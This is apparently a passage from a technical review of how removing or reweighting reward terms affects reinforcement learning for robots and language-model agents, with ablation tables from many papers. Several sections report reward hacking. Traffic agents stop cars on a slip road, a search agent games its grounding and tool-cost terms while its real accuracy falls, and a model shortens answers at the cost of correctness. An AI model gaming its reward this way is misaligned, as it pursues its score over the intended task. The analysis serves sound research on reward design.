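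Li and colleagues measured task success in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Leaving out curiosity lowered the success rate from 74 to 61 per cent when other rewards were sparse, and from 85 to 79 per cent when the agent also earned a reward for good reasoning. The prediction error also trained the agent's vision, so these comparisons remove more than a reward term. Li and colleagues suggest that curiosity can stand in for the reasoning reward, but removing that reward lowered success by 18 percentage points with curiosity and 16 without it, so curiosity did not reduce the loss.

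Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPEPO*, trained language-model agents that can try different actions in up to four copies of the same environment at once. One exploration reward falls when the agent repeats an action, and another when it repeats an action in the same state. These rewards increase the credit for varied steps in attempts that did better than average and reduce the blame for varied steps in the others, rather than simply adding to the reward for success. If all attempts at a task do equally well, varied steps get no extra credit.

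The tests were ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Success rates for the model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Version | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exploration rewards | 98.6 | 97.8 | 61.4 |
| No reward for varied actions | 97.1 | 97.0 | 59.0 |
| No reward for varied transitions | 96.4 | 98.5 | 59.2 |
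| Neither | 96.4 | 98.5 | 60.6 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 97.8 | 58.9 |

Zhang and colleagues write that removing both rewards hurts more than removing one, but their results show the reverse on ScienceWorld, where the agent with neither reward came within a point of the full method. All the differences are small, and the table gives no range across repeated training runs.

The agents' behaviour changed more clearly. With both rewards, they repeated fewer actions and transitions and tried a wider variety of actions. Zhang and colleagues counted repetitions with the same formulas that define the rewards, so fewer repetitions mainly show that training worked as intended. They also tracked the length of attempts and describe those of the full method as more efficient. On ALFWorld, the model already succeeded at more than 93 per cent of tasks before reinforcement learning began,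 which left little room for better exploration to improve the results.

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, report much larger effects. Their method, exploration-aware policy optimisation, trains an agent to investigate when it lacks information, including after training has finished. The agent can try an action, note what it learned, go back and choose again. A learned model scores how useful the agent's notes and plans are for completing the task. The exploration reward is either the score of the existing notes or γ² times the score with the newly seen state added, whichever is larger. The factor γ is squared because looking and then using the information takes two steps. At γ = 0.9, new information increases this reward only if it raises the score by more than about 23 per cent, and at γ = 0.5 it has to make the score more than four times as high.

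In separate experiments, the researchers removed the exploration reward and the reward for using the correct output format. The success rates below are for models with 8 billion parameters. WebShop tests online shopping, AndroidWorld tests phone use, and OSWorld tests computer use.

| Test | Full reward | No exploration reward | No format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 76.0 | 48.0 | 59.7 |
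| WebShop | 65.5 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| AndroidWorld | 82.0 | 63.1 | 73.6 |
| OSWorld | 64.2 | 48.3 | 53.9 |

Without the exploration reward, agents explored ineffectively and settled early on poor policies. The format reward mattered because the agents had to keep their plans and notes in separate fields to reuse them.

The results may differ from DPEPO's partly because Hua and colleagues' initial fine-tuning taught agents only how to return to an earlier state, so they still had to learn when to explore. Their exploration reward also contains information about the task, because the model behind it learns from successful and failed attempts. Removing it therefore takes away detailed guidance as well as an incentive to explore. Telling agents to explore did not replace the reward, and on AndroidWorld it lowered success in 8 of 12 combinations of training method and model size.

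Agents took more steps when the incentive to explore was stronger. The average ALFWorld attempt lasted 12.4 steps at γ = 0.5, 22.5 at 0.9 and 43.9 at 1. Success was highest at intermediate values, because agents that explored too much collected irrelevant information that interfered with their decisions. The exact lengths are uncertain, since Hua and colleagues report an average of 58.5 steps for their method on ALFWorld in another comparison.

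## What do penalties on effort and style hold in place in robots?

A robot can walk at a given speed in many ways, including some that would overheat its motors or break its legs. Designers discourage such gaits with penalties on effort and style, which make up most of the terms in a typical walking robot's reward. Without one of them, a robot may still reach the right speed, but with a gait that would not work on real hardware.

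### The terms of a walking reward

*CARO* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots, uses a fairly typical set of 14 reward terms. The robot earns up to 1.5 per step for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Most of the other terms are penalties.

| What the term measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded speed | 1.0 | Walk at the right speed |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Turn as commanded |
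| Seconds a foot spent in the air, minus 0.5, when it lands | 1.0 | Take proper steps |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −2.0 | Prevent bouncing |
| Speed of rolling and pitching, squared | −0.05 | Prevent rocking |
| Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 | Keep the body level |
| Difference from a body height of 0.36 metres, squared | −1.0 | Prevent crouching |
| Joint torque, squared | −0.00001 | Save energy |
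| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.00000025 | Prevent jerky movement |
| Change in action since the last step, squared | −0.01 | Prevent jerky commands |
| Number of unwanted contacts | −1.0 | Avoid collisions |
| Joint movement beyond a set limit | −10.0 | Protect the joints |
| Distance of the joints from their default positions | −0.05 | Keep a normal stance |
| Speed of feet that are touching the ground | −0.05 | Prevent slipping |

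The purposes are mostly based on the explanations of similar terms in *FT-WBC* (2026), *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) and *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025).

As in *HLO-AMP*, the weights alone do not show which terms matter most. If twelve joints each exert 10 newton-metres, the torque penalty is only 0.012. If the body moves up or down at 0.5 metres per second, the penalty is 0.5, a third of the maximum reward for following commands. A foot that lands after only 0.1 seconds in the air reduces the reward by 0.4, so the air-time term also discourages rapid tapping.

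Weights also vary between projects. *RuN* (2025), which trains a humanoid, penalises sliding feet with a weight of 1.0. This is twenty times the weight in *CARO*, although the rest of the reward differs too.

### Energy use and gait

Several of these penalties overlap, and a single penalty on energy may have much of the same effect. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot with a reward of only three parts. The first penalised sideways drift, turning and deviations from the target speed. The second subtracted 0.04 times the motors' mechanical power. The third was a survival bonus, set to exactly cancel the speed penalty for a robot standing still.

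Fu and colleagues' reward did not specify a gait, but their robot learned to walk at a target speed of 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5. When they removed the energy term from the reward, the robot tapped its feet rapidly at all three speeds, and in one case fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. They warn that such fast joint movements can burn out a real robot's motors.

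Fu and colleagues also tracked five common penalties that they had left out of the reward, covering torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and actions. All five fell during training as the robot used less energy. This suggests that the energy term made them largely unnecessary in this set-up, but Fu and colleagues still propose adding penalties, such as one on ground impacts, to protect the hardware on rough terrain.

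The energy term was not enough by itself either. When the robot trained on flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground, all 10 runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits.

### Damage that simulation does not show

Some penalties prevent problems that appear only on a real robot. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoids in simulation to play one-on-one football. The humanoids learned fast gaits and hard kicks that often broke the real robots' knee gears. They also learned to lean forward, which made them faster but often made the real robots lose their balance and fall.

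Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty for high knee torque and a reward for staying upright. The robots then rarely broke their knee gears and still played well. At 0.02 per step, the upright reward could add at most 40 over a full 50-second match, compared with 1,000 for scoring a goal. In an ablation that measured only walking speed in simulation, deleting the upright reward might have looked better.

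### Removing terms one at a time

More recent ablations show that some style terms matter much more than others. *PGTT* (2025) tested a four-legged robot on stairs with 7-centimetre steps. Removing a reward that guides the timing of each foot's swing lowered the success rate from 83.4 to 75.5 per cent, but hardly affected how well the robot followed speed commands. Removing a penalty on foot contact lowered the success rate only to 82.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

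In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), a robot had to walk on either four legs or three. Without a term that regularises its gait, it learned to bounce repeatedly in both modes. *Gait in Eight* (2025), which is about robots that learn to walk on real hardware, compared a reward for following commands with one that also included penalties. The penalties halved the number of falls during training at the same target speed. Falls are a particular problem on real hardware because they wear out the robot and someone may have to reset it.

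*Acrobotics* (2025) removed individual penalties from the reward of a four-legged robot that climbs over obstacles. The penalties on torque and on changes in action were crucial to the robot's success. Removing the penalty on changes in torque or on joint acceleration made little difference. The paper suggests that their weights were too small to matter, since the weight on changes in torque was a million times smaller than the weight on changes in action.

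That explanation is plausible, but the gap looks larger than it is because the two terms use different units. For example, squaring a change of 10 newton-metres gives 100, while squaring a change of 0.1 in an action gives 0.01. The torque penalty would then be about 100 times smaller, not a million times.

Another possible reason is that the terms overlap. Penalising changes in action also discourages sudden changes in torque, so the robot may have moved smoothly even without the second penalty. Removing one of two overlapping terms can have no effect even if removing both would ruin the gait, so testing this requires removing them together.

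### When a shorter reward is enough

Rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 10 to train the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids. The robots learned to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes after 15 minutes of training on a single graphics processor, and the researchers also ran the policies on real robots.

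Their reward covers speed, turning, foot height, posture, foot placement, survival and changes in action, with no separate penalty for energy, torque or foot slip. Other parts of the training partly replace the missing terms. The joint limits set the range of the robot's actions, episodes end if anything but a foot touches the ground, and mirrored training data encourages a symmetrical gait. The experiments show that a short reward can work, but they don't show what a longer one would have added, because they compare learning algorithms rather than long and short rewards.

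Better training data can also replace reward terms. *OmniRetarget* (2025) trains humanoids to copy recorded movements while handling objects and needs only five reward terms. It argues that earlier systems needed extra terms, such as those for foot contact time, to make up for errors in the recorded movements.

*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) also leaves out a separate energy penalty but keeps terms for posture and changes in action. Its simulated humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience. Stiffer joint control and mirrored data reduced falls during training from over 2,000 to about 440 without changing the reward.

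### Why a small change in weight can change the gait

Suppose a robot can use three gaits. Gait A has a speed of 2.0 and an energy cost of 10, gait B has a speed of 1.5 and a cost of 4, and gait C lies in between, with a speed of 1.7 and a cost of 7. If the reward is speed minus w times energy, the gaits score as follows:

| Energy weight w | Gait A | Gait B | Gait C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
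| 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 0.09 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Gaits A and B earn equal reward when 2 − 10w = 1.5 − 4w, which gives w = 0.5/6, or about 0.083. Raising the weight from 0.08 to 0.09 therefore changes the best gait from A to B, cutting speed by a quarter and energy use by 60 per cent. Deleting an energy term with a weight of 0.08 doesn't change the best gait, which is already A.

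No value of w gives gait C the highest score, because C beats A only if w is above 0.1 and beats B only if w is below about 0.067. A designer could still want C. If the battery holds 8 units of energy for each trip, A is impossible and C is the fastest option left. A weighted sum never selects C because using A on half the trips and B on the other half gives an average speed of 1.75, which is faster than C, for the same average energy of 7. A robot with that battery can't use this mix, since it would run out of power on every trip with gait A.

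Abrupt changes can also occur when the reward stays the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and epidemic response. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, but in some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. With four of the nine rewards, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, and their score on the intended objective fell sharply.

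In one example, agents controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and received a reward for high average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

Only one of the four abrupt changes involved a reward with the right terms but the wrong weights. Its penalty for changing lanes was too small. Another reward left out the political cost of epidemic restrictions, which amounts to deleting a term. However, Pan and colleagues did not gradually change a term's weight to see whether behaviour switched. In the gait example, their experiments correspond to keeping w at 0.08 while giving the robot a larger network. If a small network could learn only gait B, the robot might switch to gait A once the network was large enough, even with the same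 reward.

### How penalties can hold back learning

Effort penalties can leave an untrained robot stuck standing still, as removing the progress reward did in the earlier example. Suppose a robot with two motors chooses each action at random between −1 and 1, and each step's reward is reduced by 0.5 times the total size of its actions. The robot loses about 500 in reward over a 1,000-step episode. It can avoid that loss immediately by standing still, although moving well would earn up to 1 per step.

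Fu and colleagues' robot passed through this stage, first learning to stand still using very little energy, at around iteration 500 of 15,000, and only then starting to walk. Haarnoja and colleagues' robots got stuck when they tried to learn football without first training separately to get up and to score. With a penalty for being on the ground, they learned to get up but then stood still, even though the reward also encouraged walking towards the ball. When they were rewarded only for goals, they never learned to get up, and instead rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg.

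Bohlinger and Peters reward a robot for matching its target acceleration without penalising it for standing still. Their reward term is a(2g − a) divided by a constant, where a is the robot's acceleration and g is the target. The term is zero when the robot stands still and highest when it matches the target. A common alternative, penalising the squared difference between a and g, would penalise the robot for standing still.

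Seo and colleagues instead raise the penalties as the robot learns to stay upright for longer, and report that this makes exploration considerably easier. Schumacher and colleagues adapt the weight on muscle effort during training. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a way to balance low effort against the other goals of walking.

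### Learning the task before adding penalties

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-stage method that leaves the penalties out at first, like the one in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. The method then adds them at full weight once the agent's policy has scored well enough on its own value estimates for a set period.

They used 15 simulated control tasks and added a penalty on the size of the agent's actions. For each task, they compared the two-stage method with training on the full reward from the start, using two learning algorithms, two penalty weights and four random seeds. The table gives some of the scores for soft actor-critic trained with a penalty weight of 1, with the standard deviation across seeds. All scores include the penalty at a fixed weight of 0.5.

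| Task | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | −118 ± 2 | 630 ± 55 |
| Run on two legs | −103 ± 42 | 196 ± 45 |
| Walk on two legs | 578 ± 99 | 648 ± 96 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 911 ± 10 | 914 ± 2 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −8 ± 254 | −131 ± 467 |
| Swim like a fish | −65 ± 119 | −262 ± 296 |
| Turn an object to a target (easy version) | 293 ± 488 | 11 ± 576 |

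Freitag and colleagues conclude that the two-stage method is equal or better in almost all cases, but their full results are more mixed. Across all 60 comparisons, the average score was higher with two stages in 36, lower in 23 and the same in one. The ranges in the table overlapped in all but eight comparisons. The two-stage method scored higher in all eight, which came from the tasks of spinning an object and running on two legs.

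The method gave little benefit in pole balancing, where small actions already help with the task. In the swimming task, none of the soft actor-critic agents learned well enough to reach the second stage, so they never trained with the penalty. Their final score still included the penalty for large actions, which may explain why they did worse. In the easy turning task, agents switched to the second stage after about 1.6 million of the 2 million training steps on average, which left little time to adapt to the penalty.

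The benefit of two-stage training was clearer for a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Its extra reward terms covered smooth driving, a preferred speed and staying near a planned path. As the weight of these terms increased, robots trained on all the terms from the start reached the goal less often, while two-stage training with soft actor-critic kept the success rate high. Both versions left out a collision penalty because in earlier tests it had mainly hindered exploration and had not improved the final policy.

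In the three control tasks that Freitag and colleagues examined further, resetting the neural networks after the first stage, which erased what the agent had learned, made the results much worse. Deleting the stored experience made little difference in those tasks, but it did serious harm for the wheeled robot. Introducing the extra terms gradually worked about as well as adding them all at once. Freitag and colleagues also cite Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), who found a three-stage method largely ineffective for self-driving trucks.

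### Constraints in place of penalties

Instead of choosing a penalty weight, a designer can set a limit, such as 60 joules per episode, and have the agent earn as much reward as possible within it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, did this for a 70-centimetre humanoid. Their method subtracts λ times the energy used above the limit, and adjusts λ after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + β × (energy used − limit))

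Here β sets the speed of adjustment. λ rises when the robot uses more energy than the limit and falls when it uses less. λ starts at zero so that the robot can begin to learn before the penalty becomes large, much as in a reward curriculum.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained robots with an ordinary energy penalty at nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. None gave a satisfactory balance, because low weights did not reduce energy use and high ones made the robots unstable and prone to falling. The robot trained with the limit walked steadily and used less than half as much energy as the one trained with an ordinary penalty.

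The comparison does not show that limits are better in every respect. *ECO* discounts future energy use more heavily than future reward (the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.994 per step), whereas an ordinary energy penalty has the same discount factor as the rest of the reward. The gradual rise of λ may also explain some of the gain.

A limit on average energy does not solve the problem with gait C either. For any fixed λ, the robot is still maximising a weighted sum, so A or B scores higher than C. With an average limit of 7, the best solution is to use A half the time and B the other half. C becomes the best choice only if the limit applies to every trip.

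The designer still has to choose the limit. This is easier than choosing a weight, because joules have a physical meaning, but each search took Huang and colleagues about four hours. Convergence also became harder as they added more constraints. They therefore used only two, one on energy and one on gait symmetry, and kept 12 ordinary reward terms, including penalties on jerky actions and self-collisions.

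## What happens when terms are dropped in training language-model agents?

Language models also learn from rewards with several terms. A model that answers maths questions may get a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a small bonus for using the required format, and a penalty for writing too much. An agent that can search or run programs before answering may also get a penalty for each tool call. The effect of removing a term depends partly on how the training method uses rewards to update the model.

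### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and each finished answer is an episode. For many questions, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

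advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 for being correct and the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from their scores. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, discards questions for which the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more questions until the batch is full.

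When all the answers in a GRPO group get the same reward for correctness, any other reward term can break the tie. Suppose all the answers to a hard question are wrong, half of them are 200 tokens long and half 400, and the reward includes a small length penalty. The short answers then have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks by the same factor. The advantages become zero only if the penalty is removed. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division, so a smaller weight does reduce the push towards short answers.

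### A search agent with five reward terms

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a detailed account of changing an agent's reward. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed index of Wikipedia. The agent writes a query, reads the passages returned, and then either searches again or answers.

In an early run, the agent earned reward only for matching the correct answer. It improved until about step 2,000 and then levelled off, below the score of a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Part of the problem was a limit on turns, which cut the agent off on questions that needed several searches. Allowing four turns raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. But the agent also answered from memory when it should have searched, and a lucky guess earned the same reward as an answer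 found in a passage.

Verma then designed a reward with five terms:

| Term | Effect on reward | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Answer overlap (F1) | Adds 0 to 1 | Words shared with the correct answer |
| Grounding | Adds | Answer words that appear in the retrieved passages |
| Tool cost | Subtracts | Number of searches or turns |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Repeated or similar queries |
| Malformed calls | Subtracts | Searches in the wrong format |

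F1 gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent writes "Marie Curie in Paris", F1 is 0.67, while an exact-match test gives zero.

Training collapsed when F1 was the only reward term, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The agent made far more searches than it needed, many of them nearly identical, without becoming more accurate. An extra search occasionally helps and F1 doesn't penalize it, so the agent had no incentive to stop searching.

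Adding up all five terms led to a different failure. At step 500 the agent answered 26.8 per cent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 its training score had risen to about 0.50, but that share had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Verma describes the agent as learning to look busy, but at that point it made only about one query per question and scored about 88 per cent on grounding. Those figures fit an agent that takes its answer from the first passages it finds to avoid searching further.

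Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

In a plain sum, a wrong answer can still earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties. Verma changed this by multiplying the four other terms by a gate that opens as F1 rises:

reward = F1 + gate × (grounding − penalties)

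gate = F1 × σ(F1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.311 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.731 when F1 is 1. Three invented answers show the effect, with the other four terms combined into one figure:

| Answer | F1 | Other terms | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, tidy search | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Partly right, tidy search | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
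| More accurate, untidy search | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

When the reward terms are simply added, the tidy search that gets less of the answer right receives the highest reward, whereas with the gate, the most accurate answer does.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from earning higher rewards with worse answers. In a later ablation without the gate, training did not collapse, but the agent performed worse. Replacing the gate with a constant gave the worst result of the ablations that changed the reward's structure. The rewards in these two ablations are both plain sums and differ only in their weights, so the weights seem to matter as well as the gate.

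A smooth gate gives different scores to answers that are partly right, which leaves fewer ties within a group than an on–off switch would. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weak reason, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. *SAAS* (2026), another method for training search agents, uses a switch that counts the search reward only when F1 is exactly 1. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards extra searching, but multiplies that bonus by the reward for the answer so that the agent can't earn it with a worthless answer.

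The gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is wrong, so an agent that searches twenty times and fails gets the same reward as one that searches once and fails. If F1 is close to zero on nearly every attempt, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing from the other terms. For such a model, Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

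Evidence from another task also favours putting correctness first. *G3PO* (2026) combined a check of the final answer with a second model's score for the reasoning. A weighted sum of the two brought little or no gain under GRPO. Ranking correctness ahead of the reasoning score beat every weighted version on every benchmark, and beat the strongest by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

### What the search-agent runs leave open

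Verma planned to remove the terms one at a time but did not finish. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without tool cost paused at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty was still in the queue. The F1-only run removed all four extra terms at once, so it can't show which of them had prevented the collapse. The tool-cost penalty is the obvious candidate for preventing repeated searches, but the run without it is unfinished.

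The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma has not reconciled them, and the gap between them is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent under the plain sum. The account comes from one author working with small models, so it is more useful for showing which failures to look for than for estimating how often they occur.

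Verma attributes the F1-only collapse to a lack of "gradient diversity". F1 pushes the model in one direction, and once that push fades, nothing else drives learning. With several terms, some are likely to keep varying after F1 has stopped. This is plausible in GRPO, because answers with equal F1 can still differ in grounding or cost. It remains a hypothesis, because the F1-only run doesn't separate the benefit of having several terms from the benefit of a penalty for searching. The idea also can't apply when every answer in a group has an F1 of zero, because the gate then removes the other terms.

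Extra terms can also cause a collapse. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with five runs for each of three rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 48.4% | 287 |
| The same, plus length and repetition terms | 22.8% | 412 |
| The same, plus length, repetition and reasoning terms | 29.9% | 385 |

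Three of the five runs that added only the length and repetition terms collapsed. The length term rewarded longer text, up to 500 tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model could still gain by writing more when every answer in a group was wrong. The reasoning term rewarded phrases such as "Step 1". Nearly all answers then included them, but so did 65 per cent of answers from models with only correctness and format rewards. The weight on format also changed from 0.2 to 0.05, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of removing a term.

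*Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) removed reward terms one at a time in training a model that turns questions into database queries, while always keeping the main correctness reward. Removing the grammar reward lowered average performance by 3.78 per cent, removing the format reward by 3.39 per cent and removing the penalty for overlong answers by 1.82 per cent. Without the grammar reward, the model more often wrote queries that would not run.

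*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared a small game-playing agent trained with and without an exploration-related penalty. The agent trained with the penalty revisited fewer locations and finished in fewer actions, though each setting was run only once.

### Removing the reward for staying in one language

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 trained an earlier version of the model with rewards only for correctness and format. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

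*DeepSeek-R1* tests the effect of removing the language-consistency reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths performance was about the same either way, and coding was slightly better without the reward. The developers kept it because people find the output easier to read.

The effect was larger in *Think Natively* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in several languages. Removing the language reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. A program that checks only the final number can't detect this change, and the model probably reasoned better in English than in the other languages.

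*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports that explanation. Restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved its results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The paper also found that DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages despite its consistency reward.

When the output language is part of the task, removing the language-consistency reward can lower the main score too. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, with a reward for matching the meaning of a reference translation. Without a language-consistency reward, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in its output. It matched the reference's meaning best when trained with both rewards.

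### Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(p/p₀) over the model's own answers

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the reference model, usually the starting model, gives it. If training raises an answer's probability from 1 to 50 per cent, log(p/p₀) is about 3.9. For that answer, a β of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 0.004, far less than the reward of 1 for being correct. A β of 0.3 gives a penalty of about 1.2, which is more than the reward. GRPO usually subtracts the penalty from the training objective instead of from each answer's reward, so the penalty can move the model back towards the reference model even when all the answers in a group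 get the same reward.

*DAPO* drops the drift penalty, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. It does not test this change separately from its others. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that when another model predicts what people would prefer, the penalty keeps answers close to those on which the predictions are reliable. A program that checks answers makes no such predictions, so this reason for the penalty no longer applies.

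Other recipes keep the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) penalizes its agents for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* sets the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaces the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. With these replacements, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but does not cap its eventual distance from the starting model.

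In some experiments, removing the penalty harmed training even when answers could be checked. *UpSkill* (2026) found that adding the penalty stabilised a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and prevented a collapse that was common without it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when the only reward came at the end, and its error rose during training. That penalty measured drift from the model that had written the current batch of answers, so the result is stronger evidence for limiting the size of each update than for staying near the starting model.

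The effect on diversity depends on how varied the starting model's answers are. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. It compared the penalty with a replay method, which keeps reminding the model of correct solutions it found earlier. Success here means that at least one of eight attempts is correct:

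| Task and method | Diversity score | Success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91, so penalising the trained model for moving away from it preserved variety. On MathIR, the same penalty kept somewhat more variety but left the model failing most of the problems.

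The usual KL penalty also does little to prevent the loss of valid solutions. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often and the trained model uses only one. The KL divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, which adds a penalty of only 0.0007 when β is 0.001. *ARMOR* (2026) argues more generally that this form of KL penalises answers the reference model would rarely give, but not the loss of answers it would often give. In its experiments, the penalty did not make training both stable and effective.

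*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a drift penalty moderately slowed the collapse of answer length when the reward was the model's own confidence rather than a check of its answers. At the end of training, answers were longer in runs with the penalty than in runs without it.

### Length penalties and shorter answers

Without a length term, answers tend to grow even when the extra text does not help. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's answers to maths questions it could already solve reliably. After 400 training steps, the answers were 40 to 45 per cent longer than the shortest ones from any stage of training with high enough accuracy. Much of the growth came with repeated phrases and words of hesitation.

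They trace this to the way GRPO compares answers. When all the answers to an easy question are correct, their advantages are zero, so training on them does not push the model to keep them short. Harder questions still change the model, and the longer reasoning it learns from them spreads to easy questions because the same network answers both.

A penalty on every token can shorten answers at a high price. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. On a set of school maths problems, its results imply these average rewards:

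| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The reward rose as accuracy fell, because the model gained more reward by writing less than it lost by making mistakes. Without the length term, the model at step 0 would have the highest reward of the three.

A penalty that applies only to very long answers is less risky. The penalty in *DAPO* starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480. Adding it to a recipe that already included other changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 38 to 41 per cent. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy first rose and then fell as answers got longer. The best strength depended on the model and the type of penalty.

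Penalising the length of wrong answers is especially risky. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) kept a bonus for short correct answers and tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on the length of incorrect ones. Every run with a weight above zero collapsed into short, less accurate answers. The paper concludes that the presence of the penalty mattered, not its size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would explain this for questions where every answer was wrong, because it makes a small weight push towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one. Setting the weight to zero prevented the collapse but did not guarantee stable training.

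### Agents that stop searching too early

An agent can save reward by skipping a search as well as by writing less. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) works out when a tool call is worth its cost. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses η and the call costs c. The call raises the average reward only if:

increase in accuracy > c/(1 + η)

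If a search deducts 0.1 from the reward and wrong answers carry no penalty, the search has to raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points to increase the expected reward. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers lowers that threshold to 5 points.

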